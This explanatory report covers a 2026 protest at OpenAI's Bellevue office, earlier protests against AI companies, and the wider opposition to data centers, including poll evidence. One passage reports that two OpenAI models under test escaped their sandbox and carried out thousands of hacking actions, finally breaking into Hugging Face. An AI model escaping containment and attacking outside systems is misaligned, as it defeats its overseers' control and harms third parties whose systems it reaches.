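# The August 2026 protest at OpenAI's Bellevue office by activists dressed as rogue AI agents

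## What happened at OpenAI's Bellevue office on 14 August 2026

On Friday 14 August 2026, activists gathered at City Center Plaza, an office tower in downtown Bellevue, Washington, where OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has an engineering office. They dressed as rogue "AI agents" in hot pink vests and brought balloons and whistles. Some danced and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" in the lobby. Five groups, at least two of them climate groups, organized the action. It was the Seattle-area stop of "Dump Big Tech", a series of August protests that urged politicians to break with large technology companies and, by the organizers' count, reached more than 20 states.

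The activists dressed as rogue AI agents. An AI model is a trained AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and many copies of one model can run at once. An AI agent is a running copy that has tools and a task and takes many steps on its own, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. People call an agent rogue when it acts outside the limits its developers set. They disagree about whether the word implies intent, but the joke in the costume didn't depend on that.

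The song mocked a security incident from the previous month, in which two OpenAI models being tested escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems and the internet. Over four days they reportedly carried out about 17,600 hacking actions and finally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The balloons suggest a birthday party for the escape, and the lyrics sound like a play on "Happy Birthday to You".

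### What is known about the day

Nearly everything known about the protest comes from one short article that GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, published the following Monday. The article does not make clear whether a reporter was there. The basic facts are not in much doubt, because its photographs show the scene at the tower. But the photographs came from Troublemakers, one of the organizers, which had a stake in how the protest looked.

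GeekWire wrote that "some members of the group" entered the lobby, but did not say how many, or how many people were in the whole group. Nobody appears to have published an attendance count since. GeekWire also did not report how long the singing lasted, whether building staff asked anyone to leave, or whether any protester tried to get past the lobby to OpenAI's floors.

The article does not mention police or arrests in Bellevue. It does mention that 13 student protesters were arrested earlier that week after occupying OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, D.C. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, dated that occupation to 10 August. A reporter who covered those arrests would probably have mentioned any in Bellevue, so there were most likely none, but no police statement confirms this.

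GeekWire summarized what the organizers told it but quoted none of them by name, and the organizers do not seem to have published their own statement about the day. GeekWire also asked OpenAI for comment and reported no reply. It is unclear whether the employees upstairs noticed the protest or what they thought of it. The national press covered it, mostly to make fun of it.

GeekWire reported that the protesters were concerned about data centers, energy use, and an AI race that they say is accelerating beyond anyone's control. Data centers are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and other online services. They use a lot of electricity and often water, so the first two concerns are nearly the same, and much of the national campaign focused on them. The vests and the song, which alluded to a hacking incident, addressed only the third concern, that companies are building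 systems they cannot control.

### The organizers

GeekWire listed five organizers: the Oil & Gas Action Network, Troublemakers Community, Washington AI Resistance, the Salish Sea Action Collective and QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using ChatGPT. The Oil & Gas Action Network and Troublemakers train people in direct action, which is protest that intervenes at a site instead of only petitioning or marching. Examples include entering or occupying a lobby, and singing in the lobby of an office tower is a mild form.

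Troublemakers is the best documented of the groups. It began in Seattle in early 2024, when the local climate organization 350 Seattle's *March 23 Newsletter* (2024) introduced it as "a new kid in town". Several longtime members and friends of 350 Seattle had founded it to connect, support and train people for direct action on climate justice and "aligned movements". It had already held its first action, and volunteers were about to paint banners for another, directed at Amazon. A large technology company was therefore among its earliest targets, more than two years before the song in Bellevue.

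The "aligned movements" soon took up much of the calendar. In posts on the social network Bluesky between July and November 2025, Troublemakers (2025) advertised "Federal Building Fridays", a regular lunchtime rally outside a federal building in Seattle in support of government workers and immigrants. It also promoted a boycott of the phone company T-Mobile and pickets against Elon Musk's car company Tesla. By its own count, more than 300 people turned out for the Tesla picket at one Seattle shopping center on 16 August 2025. Most of these actions were rallies and boycotts, which didn't require anyone to enter a building.

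The posts also show where the style of the Bellevue protest came from. A line-dancing crew joined one Friday rally in July 2025, and the Halloween rally was a costume and sign parade. That October the group also shared a whistle code for warning neighbors about immigration agents, in which intermittent blasts meant agents were nearby and a continuous blast meant an arrest was in progress. GeekWire did not report whether the whistles in Bellevue carried any of that meaning or were just noise.

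In 2026 Troublemakers offered a course in planning such protests. Its sign-up form, *Agents of Change* (2026), describes three webinars and a weekend in person that cover strategy and history, safety and de-escalation, levels of risk, and the roles people take. Participants work in affinity groups, small teams of people who trust one another and act together repeatedly, and the course ends with a real action. No published source connects the title with the pink-vested "agents", and activists were using the phrase "agents of change" long before anyone worried about AI agents.

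The Oil & Gas Action Network works further from Seattle and further from AI. On its own page, it describes its purpose as supporting grassroots movements "to end the era of fossil fuels" through an "actions-led approach" to training and organizing. According to an entry in the Bay Area Progressive Directory, it has trained more than 5,000 activists and supported more than 200 actions since 2021. The entry uses the same language as the network's page and appears to be its description of itself, so the figures are probably its own. They were last checked in early 2025 at the latest. They would still make the network the most experienced of the five at staging this kind of protest.

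Washington AI Resistance, or WA-AIR, is the only local organizer whose name refers to AI, and it grew out of the same circle. In October 2025 Troublemakers called data centers "a climate disaster" on Bluesky, but said it wanted machine learning to go ahead "with the right guardrails". The next month it co-hosted a public discussion. Seattle DSA, Troublemakers, and 350 Seattle's *AI People's Forum* (2025) describes the event as a conversation about "who controls the future", not a tech talk. (Seattle DSA is the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America.) The first session covered data centers, water and energy, and later ones were to cover work, democracy and daily life.

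WA-AIR grew out of those forums, according to Common Dreams, and spent the state's 2026 legislative session backing bills to regulate AI and data centers. The site's account, which is sympathetic to the network, says most of the bills failed after tech lobbyists had watered them down. The network stayed together and turned to local fights. On 9 June 2026, Seattle's city council passed a one-year moratorium on building data centers in the city. 350 Seattle's *Data Center Resistance* credits a public outcry and more than 100,000 messages of opposition. In both the state and city campaigns, the people behind the Bellevue protest had worked through the ordinary channels of bills, hearings and letters.

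WA-AIR's platform covers more than data centers. Washington AI Resistance's *People's AI Bill of Rights* demands fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and accuses technology billionaires of using campaign contributions to stop regulation before it starts. It calls the corporate race for AI "an existential threat to our communities, our jobs, and our future". Among AI researchers, "existential" usually refers to human extinction or something close to it. Here it also covers livelihoods and towns, which helps explain how a group can complain about water use and escaped AI models in the same afternoon and see both as part of the same issue.

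GeekWire named the Salish Sea Action Collective but did not describe its purpose, members or past activities. The group's name refers to the inland waters of Washington and British Columbia.

Two of the five groups, Troublemakers and the Oil & Gas Action Network, come from climate activism by their own descriptions. When Troublemakers interrupted a panel that October, Bishop (2026), in *AI optimism meets data center backlash as protesters disrupt Seattle AI Week*, still called its members climate activists. WA-AIR includes both climate groups and socialists. QuitGPT did not come from climate activism, and there is no basis for classifying the Salish Sea group. The five groups are not fully independent of one another, because Troublemakers and the Oil & Gas Action Network both belong to WA-AIR.

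### The office and the city around it

The tower, City Center Plaza, was a natural target for protesters near Seattle because it houses OpenAI's biggest office outside its San Francisco headquarters. The company came to Bellevue in 2024 and opened the new office on Thursday 5 March 2026 at a ceremony that several city council members attended, according to Downtown Bellevue, a local news site. Bellevue's mayor, Mo Malakoutian, cut the ribbon with Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications. OpenAI had bought Raji's Bellevue startup, Statsig, for $1.1 billion the year before, and GeekWire reported that Statsig "forms the nucleus of the new office".

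OpenAI had about 250 employees in the region when the office opened. They worked on two floors, with an option to add ten more floors, under a lease of nearly 300,000 square feet with room for as many as 1,400 people. In February, GeekWire found more than 300 people in the Seattle area who listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn, up from around 169 the previous September, though that count relies on self-reported profiles. Either way, the office was growing fast and was still mostly empty. The number of people working there by August is not public.

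The Bellevue site is an office, not a data center. CoStar's *OpenAI latest to lease former Microsoft space in Bellevue near Seattle* cites city documents that show a kitchen, a cafe, a connecting stairway and desks for about 370 people. Visitors to the opening also saw a library and a game room. The computers that train and run OpenAI's models are elsewhere, so a protest at the office about electricity and water was aimed at the company rather than the facilities that use them. The teams in Bellevue work on ChatGPT, research, advertising, partnerships and infrastructure. The infrastructure work may be the nearest link to the protesters' main complaint, but at a software company the term can mean anything from internal tools to computing capacity.

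The distinction also matters for the quarrel with the city, because Bellevue has been courting office tenants. Malakoutian, who spent eight years at Amazon before becoming mayor in January 2026, argued a month into the job that businesses are "an engine that helps pay for our infrastructure, parks, schools and local improvements" and that the city cannot meet its goals without them. In the same GeekWire article, *Bellevue's new mayor wants to move at the speed of innovation*, the mayor said companies pick Bellevue for its predictable permits, modern infrastructure, safe streets and good schools. Malakoutian was less enthusiastic about the label "AI hub", which "doesn't mean much if it isn't grounded in community values", and wanted small businesses to share in the growth. At the opening in March, the mayor called OpenAI's arrival "a vote of confidence" in the city.

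The tower also needed new tenants. Microsoft, which used to occupy most of its 26 floors, announced in 2023 that it would not renew its lease. The property firm Broderick Group estimated that about a quarter of downtown Bellevue's office space was vacant at the end of 2025; CoStar's estimate is lower, about 14.6%. With that much space empty, a tenant with two floors and an option on ten more is good news for the landlord and the city government, regardless of its business.

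The state constitution bars the city from paying companies to come, according to the City of Bellevue's *Why Bellevue*, so in return it offers zoning incentives, faster permits with a single point of contact, and some grants for events and transportation. The city also lends its name, as it did the day after the ribbon-cutting, when it and the local chamber of commerce put on a free workshop with OpenAI. At the workshop, OpenAI's *Small Business AI Jam*, owners of restaurants, salons and shops could learn to use ChatGPT for chores like bookkeeping and scheduling.

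The mayor's argument about local finances is reasonable, but the interview included no figure for what AI companies contribute to Bellevue's budget. The argument also doesn't answer the protesters, and wasn't meant to. Someone could accept everything Malakoutian said about parks and schools and still want OpenAI to slow down. An office brings a city well-paid workers and the business that follows them, but the community that hosts a data center has to live with its power lines, water demand and noise, and the risk of an AI model breaking out of a test doesn't fall on anyone in particular.

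OpenAI is the largest of several AI companies in downtown Bellevue. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took nearly 25,000 square feet about ten minutes' walk away, GeekWire reported in early 2026. Its job listings there included core research on AI models. Crusoe, a Denver company that provides cloud computing and AI infrastructure, opened a 7,400-square-foot office with 15 employees, according to GeekWire. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for training and running large models, doubled its space to 36,000 square feet, according to another GeekWire report. OpenAI's lease is more than four times the size of those three combined. A protest about electricity might have targeted Crusoe or CoreWeave, which are closer than OpenAI to the business of running data centers. But unlike OpenAI, neither has a product that most people have heard of, and neither had just lost control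 of two AI models.

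## Protests against OpenAI and other AI companies before August 2026

By the time activists sang in the Bellevue lobby, people had been protesting outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters for two and a half years, usually in small numbers. Most of the early protesters feared that AI would escape human control. Of the five Bellevue organizers, only QuitGPT had visibly taken part in the San Francisco protests, and it began by objecting to political donations.

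### PauseAI and Stop AI, 2024 and 2025

PauseAI wants to halt work on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads a separate American organization, PauseAI US.

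On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US and a smaller group, No AGI, brought dozens of people to OpenAI's headquarters as employees were leaving work. A month earlier, OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and days later news broke that it had begun working with the Pentagon. The protesters wanted OpenAI to drop the Pentagon as a client and stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* defined as AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can.

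The two groups disagreed about whether AGI should ever be built. Elmore wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". Sam Kirchner, who ran No AGI, thought nobody should ever build it, partly because people would lose the meaning they find in work. OpenAI neither paused nor stopped developing AGI, and two years later it agreed to put its technology on the Pentagon's classified systems.

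The alliance ended because Kirchner and another activist, Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law by blocking OpenAI's doors, which PauseAI forbids. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Kirchner had moved from Seattle to the Bay Area for it.

On Saturday 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. They demanded that the government shut the company down and permanently ban AGI. The protesters refused a police offer to let them continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests for trespassing, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. Prosecutors later wrote that police had "cited" the protesters. Both accounts can be true because California police often arrest people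 for minor offenses and release them with a citation.

The blockade did little to disrupt OpenAI's work because its offices were closed that day. The court case got more attention. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, the defendants admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial to publicize their cause. In November 2025, a member of their defense team walked onstage at a San Francisco theater during an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena. Stop AI said an ordinary jury would consider the threat of human extinction for the first time.

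The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026) reports the conviction of Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, who had taught computer science at a city college for more than 40 years. She was convicted of four offenses, including trespassing and unlawful assembly, and the court set sentencing for 22 June 2026. Anyone planning to enter an OpenAI building that August could have known that a sit-in might lead to a criminal record. The Bellevue activists also went onto private property, but no report describes them blocking a door.

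### QuitGPT and the Pentagon deal

QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, began in response to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give directly to candidates.) The organizers say their first Instagram post got 20 million views. Switching from ChatGPT to a rival chatbot takes a few seconds. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the nonprofit Psst.org, the organizers said QuitGPT perfectly fitted the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's view that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy.

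The campaign grew much faster after Friday 27 February 2026, when Altman announced OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had just refused new contract terms that it argued could allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its own contract ruled out both, but many users did not believe it. Claude rose to the top of the app store and removals of the ChatGPT app jumped by nearly 300%, according to Landymore's *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense*. Nearly 1,000 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter opposing the use of their work for such surveillance and weapons.

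On Tuesday 3 March, protesters gathered at OpenAI's headquarters. They chalked slogans such as "No killer robots" on the sidewalk and chanted "Quit your job!" within earshot of employees. According to Open's *'QuitGPT'* (2026), their main demand was a public, legally binding promise that OpenAI would not help build mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. One organizer wore a cardboard robot mask and went by "The Last Friendly Robot", so the pink-vested activists in Bellevue were not the first to dress as machines at an OpenAI office.

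Estimates of the crowd's size vary nearly threefold. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, whose reporter interviewed people there, put it at about three dozen. Business Insider's *I was at a QuitGPT protest* gave 40 to 50. Landymore wrote "some fifty" but took quotes from Business Insider, so that may not be a separate count. The photographer Hunter (2026) gave the highest figure, around one hundred, in *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01*. People may have come and gone during the evening, but a crowd of about fifty fits most of these accounts.

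OpenAI changed the contract, but the protest can't have prompted the first change, which Altman announced the day before. The amendment explicitly barred the use of OpenAI's systems to surveil US citizens. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Altman called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy". The wider backlash from users and OpenAI's own staff is a more plausible cause than a protest by a few dozen people. At least one protester remained dissatisfied, telling Local News Matters (2026) that nothing public about the deal showed limits as strict as Anthropic's. OpenAI held the ribbon-cutting for its Bellevue office two days after the protest.

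### How many people quit ChatGPT

QuitGPT's own counts of its supporters are much larger than its crowds and much harder to interpret. Before the Pentagon deal, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported about 17,000 sign-ups, while Futurism reported more than 700,000 supporters, both citing figures from the campaign. The total then passed 1.2 million, according to a comment under the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported 1.5 million on 2 March, and the total soon passed 2.5 million. The organizers later told Psst.org that it had reached 4.5 million.

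These totals could include people who kept using ChatGPT. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* said the 2.5 million had canceled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or shared news of the boycott on social media. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* nevertheless reported that 2.5 million users had "already left". Psst.org's introduction to its interview credited the campaign with more than four million canceled subscriptions, while the organizers it interviewed claimed only about 200,000.

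Even the figure of 200,000 is the organizers' estimate, which Psst.org noted it had not verified. If it is right, and each of those people had been paying $20 a month for the standard plan, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of its annualized revenue, then about $25 billion. The organizers also claimed to have cut OpenAI's "market cap" by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI was a private company with no public share price. They said app removals rose by almost 600%, twice Landymore's figure. Both percentages are for a short spike, so they are weak evidence of how many of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users left for good.

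The boycott probably caused OpenAI a small financial loss and a larger embarrassment. In June, when OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) still described the boycott as growing.

### The marches of March and July 2026

Street protests were also growing, at first in London. On Saturday 28 February, up to 500 people, by the organizers' count, marched through King's Cross, where OpenAI, Meta and Google's AI lab DeepMind have offices.

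On Saturday 21 March, a new group called Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Its organizer, Michaël Trazzi, estimated the crowd at about 200 and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history, a claim that Futurism repeated without endorsing. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Campbell (2026) reported "dozens" of people outside Anthropic for the local television station, which doesn't contradict the higher estimates because it covers only the first stop. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, David Krueger, a computer science professor who marched, described about 50 people at a gathering afterward and another hundred or so on the march, for a total of around 150.

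Stop The AI Race demanded only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly did the same. The condition addressed the usual objection that a company that pauses alone hands the lead to its rivals, because no company would have to pause first. In its notice for the second march, the group argued that some executives were already close to this position. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were involved.

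The weakness of the demand is that a chief executive can make such a promise and change nothing for as long as one competitor, perhaps in another country, refuses. The promise would constrain the companies only if they could check on one another. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic's research institute made the same point. The institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so, but that the systems for verifying this did not yet exist.

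The second march, on Saturday 11 July, started at OpenAI and went on to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The notice for it read "We're going bigger this time!", and the march probably was bigger than the one in March, though nobody published a precise count. Hunter (2026) put attendance at "hundreds" in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, a photo report for the local news site Mission Local. Sloan, who marched, wrote "low hundreds". The two estimates agree but are too imprecise to show how much the crowd had grown.

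Sloan found the mood "goofy and polite" and noted a marching band and a "rabble-rousing robot". The narrow demand was a large part of the appeal for Sloan, who would not have joined a march against AI in general but liked that companies could conceivably meet this demand. They had not done so by July, when marchers asked for the same thing as in March.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between the two marches, on Friday 10 April, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. He also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Reporters soon found that he had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server. In a December 2025 message, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

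PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over two years and found no explicit call to violence in them. Stop AI said he had joined its online forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting there after being told firmly that it would.

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a reported threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. KQED identified him as Kirchner, the group's co-founder. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member that week and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. He was still missing in April 2026.

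PauseAI US responded to the November threat by publishing its rules. Volunteers sign a pledge to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers turn away signs that show blood or anything else someone could read as a threat, and one volunteer keeps the sidewalk clear.

Despite those rules, PauseAI also faced questions after April. The questions in November had been about Stop AI, which openly broke the law, whereas PauseAI had expelled people for wanting to do so. Elmore was traveling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the calls began, and complained of "being really smeared". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were worried about being linked to the attack. Sizemore thought this made nonviolent organizing more important, because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

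Scrutiny also shifted from the groups' actions to their rhetoric. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence but argued that if prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, some young and anxious follower will eventually act on it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that blaming such attacks on the existence of protest groups would be wrong. Lubrano thought ignoring the groups' concerns was more dangerous because it breeds resentment.

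Two cases are too few to show whether Weiss-Blatt or Sizemore is right. Both men had heard the warnings about extinction, as Weiss-Blatt's theory requires, but so had thousands of people who did nothing violent. Stop AI says it enforced its rule against violence in both cases, which fits Sizemore's view better. The attack doesn't seem to have deterred people from protesting, given the turnout in July.

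### What the protesters wanted

Protesters gathered at the same few offices over three concerns: losing control of advanced AI, its use for war and surveillance, and the damage to jobs and the environment. Many shared more than one of these concerns. On 3 March, Krueger warned the crowd that AI "will kill everybody", while an employee of a climate nonprofit talked to reporters about water and electricity. Krueger hoped to build a "broad anti-AI coalition". Platformer's reporter doubted that one existed yet, and noted that most of the people interviewed used AI regularly.

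Those who feared losing control of AI disagreed mainly about what would count as safe. Kirchner argued that nobody can prove something smarter than humans will stay safe forever, and pointed to the many less intelligent species that humans have wiped out. If companies must provide such proof, none can ever meet the standard, and the ban becomes permanent. PauseAI would let development resume once AGI was safe, and Elmore also wanted outside regulation because OpenAI kept revising its own promises. Stop the AI Race asked companies for a commitment but did not specify how long a pause should last.

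QuitGPT's organizers told Psst.org, "We are not an anti-AI movement." They would end their boycott once OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, and the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. None of these terms required OpenAI to stop or slow its development of AGI.

The boycott could even work against the marchers. People who left ChatGPT mostly needed another chatbot, and many chose Claude. Several protesters on 3 March told Platformer that they had been loyal to Claude all along. Less than three weeks later, Stop the AI Race began its march outside Anthropic's office. For someone who thinks the race itself is the danger, moving customers from one AI company to another achieves nothing. OpenAI's rivals had also pursued military work. Google had its own Pentagon contract, and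 Anthropic had taken part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms.

After first appealing to customers, QuitGPT started a campaign against Leading the Future, a super PAC that Brockman helped found. The campaign asks political candidates to refuse the super PAC's money. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists more than 50 allied organizations, including some from well outside AI safety, such as the climate group Sunrise.

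Protesters often mentioned jobs and the environment in interviews, but none of these groups made separate demands about them, such as asking OpenAI to limit its water use or guarantee something about electricity bills. People with those demands mostly took them to places where companies were building data centers. In February 2026, about 200 of them marched on Virginia's state capital, as many protesters as Trazzi counted in San Francisco a month later.

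## The spread of opposition to data centers, and the evidence on power, bills and water

Many disputes over data centers start among people who live near a single site. In rural Frederick County, Maryland, the community activist Elizabeth Bauer had come to accept a large Amazon project until it expanded about 1,000 acres beyond the original plans, as Kubersky reported in *US citizens are ramping up pressure on data centers* (2026). By July 2026, hundreds of local groups were fighting such projects, New York had paused the largest ones statewide, and a conservative organization had coordinated protests in 42 states.

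Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks the opposition, counted 833 active groups in 49 states at the end of March 2026, up from 396 three months earlier, according to Fortune (2026). It also counted at least 75 projects, together worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or cancelled in those three months. The total doesn't separate delays from cancellations, so companies may still spend much of that money.

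When 350 Seattle, Troublemakers and Seattle DSA held their forums in the fall of 2025, nobody had announced a large data center in Seattle, and the organizers expected to help towns in central Washington. Then, in April 2026, news broke that four companies wanted permits for at least five large data centers in the city, according to *The data center backlash that’s uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026). One would have needed a new six-story building downtown. The city council passed its moratorium about two months later, making Seattle the largest US city to have one.

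### The push for moratoriums

By June 2026, local officials had proposed more than 120 data center moratoriums in 38 states, according to Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*. Some cities and counties had adopted temporary bans, but proposals for statewide bans in at least a dozen states had made little progress, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide ban because it would have blocked a data center in a town that was struggling after its mill closed.

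New York's legislature passed a moratorium bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work, and on 14 July she signed an executive order instead. The order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year while regulators write rules on energy, water and other effects. The pause covers data centers above 50 megawatts that don't yet have permits, according to The Real Deal's *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction* (2026). Fifty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes.

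New York probably gave up little with the order, because few of the biggest data centers had gone there. The order came during Hochul's reelection campaign, when utility bills were a major issue. In a press release reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, Hochul also promised to seek an end to sales tax exemptions for massive data centers. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, wanted to let local governments make their own deals with tech companies.

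Climate and left-wing groups have led the demand for moratoriums. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group based in Washington, D.C., called for a national halt in October 2025. In December it gathered more than 230 organizations behind the demand in a letter to Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the idea nine days later. Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch told Engelfried that construction had sped up so much that "the only adequate response is to press the pause button". A pause would also give officials some leverage, because companies would have to answer questions about costs and water before building. Opponents say that moratoriums deprive communities of jobs and help China in the race to develop AI.

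### HumansFirst and the protests of 18 July

The largest day of protest came from the political right. In June, HumansFirst, a conservative group that wants stricter rules on AI, announced rallies in at least 13 places across five states, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) reported 142 protests in 42 states on Saturday 18 July. Texas had the most, with 18, followed by Georgia with 11 and California with eight.

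Amy Kremer, who chairs HumansFirst, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the movement against taxes and government spending that began in 2009. Kremer also helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. HumansFirst's website for the protests listed secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise as dangers of data centers. Most of these are objections a climate group might also raise. Kremer also warned about "the dangerous AI systems being built within" data centers, so HumansFirst, too, objected to the AI systems as well as the buildings.

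But Kremer and some of the organizers told Reuters that they did not support moratoriums like New York's. The groups asked for openness about proposed projects, protection of local resources and health, benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises. A company could meet all these demands and still build a data center. A ban on private construction would also be awkward for a movement that objects to government overreach, though Reuters did not report Kremer's reasons.

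The split over moratoriums does not follow party lines exactly. Republicans sponsored moratorium bills in Maryland and Oklahoma. In early August, Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, called for a halt to data center construction in the state until it passed new legislation, according to *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026). His Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, had proposed a "conditional moratorium" in July.

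The protests of 18 July were widespread but small. About a dozen people protested in Atlanta, about as many in Tyler, Texas, and about 50 in California's Imperial County, where temperatures were above 100°F. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes dozens of people in the rain in Kenilworth, New Jersey, shouting "We want water, not AI!" HumansFirst's spokesman had no national count that day. If the other events were about as large as the three that Reuters described, between 1,700 and 7,100 people took part nationwide. That is a rough guess, because reporters may have visited unusual sites.

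### What the polls show

Far more people oppose data centers in polls than turn up to protest. In May 2026, Gallup reported that seven in ten adults opposed an AI data center in their area and 27% favored one, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and found that 61% opposed one near their home.

Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, found much less opposition in May. In its poll of 6,872 registered voters, 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The wording may explain much of the gap, because people seem to like a data center less when the question mentions AI or a large tech company. Gallup asked about an "AI data center" and almost everyone took a side, while more than a quarter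 of Milltown's respondents did not. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June asked about data centers that support AI projects for companies such as Meta and Amazon, and only 14% would support one in their community.

In Milltown's survey, 49% of respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one. Some people would therefore accept a data center near their home but still want construction to pause, which suggests that they object to its pace or terms.

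In the Milltown poll, 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home. News reports often misstate this as only 8% living near one. The Pew Research Center found that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, so many opponents probably live fairly close to one without knowing it. Pew also found that living near a data center makes little difference to people's opinions, which is better evidence than the 8% figure that opposition does not depend on living near one.

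Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, thinks many of the newer opponents see stopping data centers as the way to stop AI development. "What they oppose is AI," he told Bove. Amanda Litman, who runs an organization that supports Democratic candidates, told Keith that data centers are the most tangible form of the threat people see in AI. The Bellevue protesters, who took complaints about data centers to an office building, fit Vila's description well.

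Annenberg's results complicate that theory. Opposition to a local data center rose by 12 points in four months, but the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was 39%, about the same as in the spring. If people were turning against data centers only because they were turning against AI, both numbers should have risen. People who already disliked AI may have extended that dislike to data centers, but they may also have been worried about something specific to the buildings. In Milltown's poll, 67% cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose construction, while roughly half were concerned about the local environment.

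### The charge that outside donors drive the opposition

Some supporters of data centers argue that national organizations have manufactured the local anger. Power the Future, an advocacy group that favors fossil fuels, claims in *Manufactured Outrage* (2026) that environmental organizations with wealthy and often anonymous donors recruit worried residents into a campaign to help Democrats and hurt President Trump.

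The group shows convincingly that national organizations have helped shape the campaign. A Food & Water Watch organizer said that New York's original moratorium bill was "our idea". In Georgia, the Sierra Club gave activists a kit with talking points and sample emails. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group in Virginia with some very rich donors, ran about 60 paid ads on Facebook and Instagram that mentioned data centers.

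The evidence about money is weaker. Power the Future points to $6.1 million that Food & Water Watch received in 2023 through a community foundation that doesn't have to name the original donor. But Food & Water Watch did not call for a moratorium until October 2025, and it campaigns on many other issues. The report does not show that anyone gave that money to fight data centers.

Funding from left-wing donors also doesn't easily explain a day of protest that a Tea Party veteran organized. Power the Future itself concedes that the residents are real and that their concerns about water and power bills "are legitimate". The industry also pays to influence opinion. Meta spent more than $6 million in late 2025 on ads in eight states and Washington, D.C., about the benefits of data centers. The claims about electricity and water can be checked regardless of who paid for the campaigns on either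 side.

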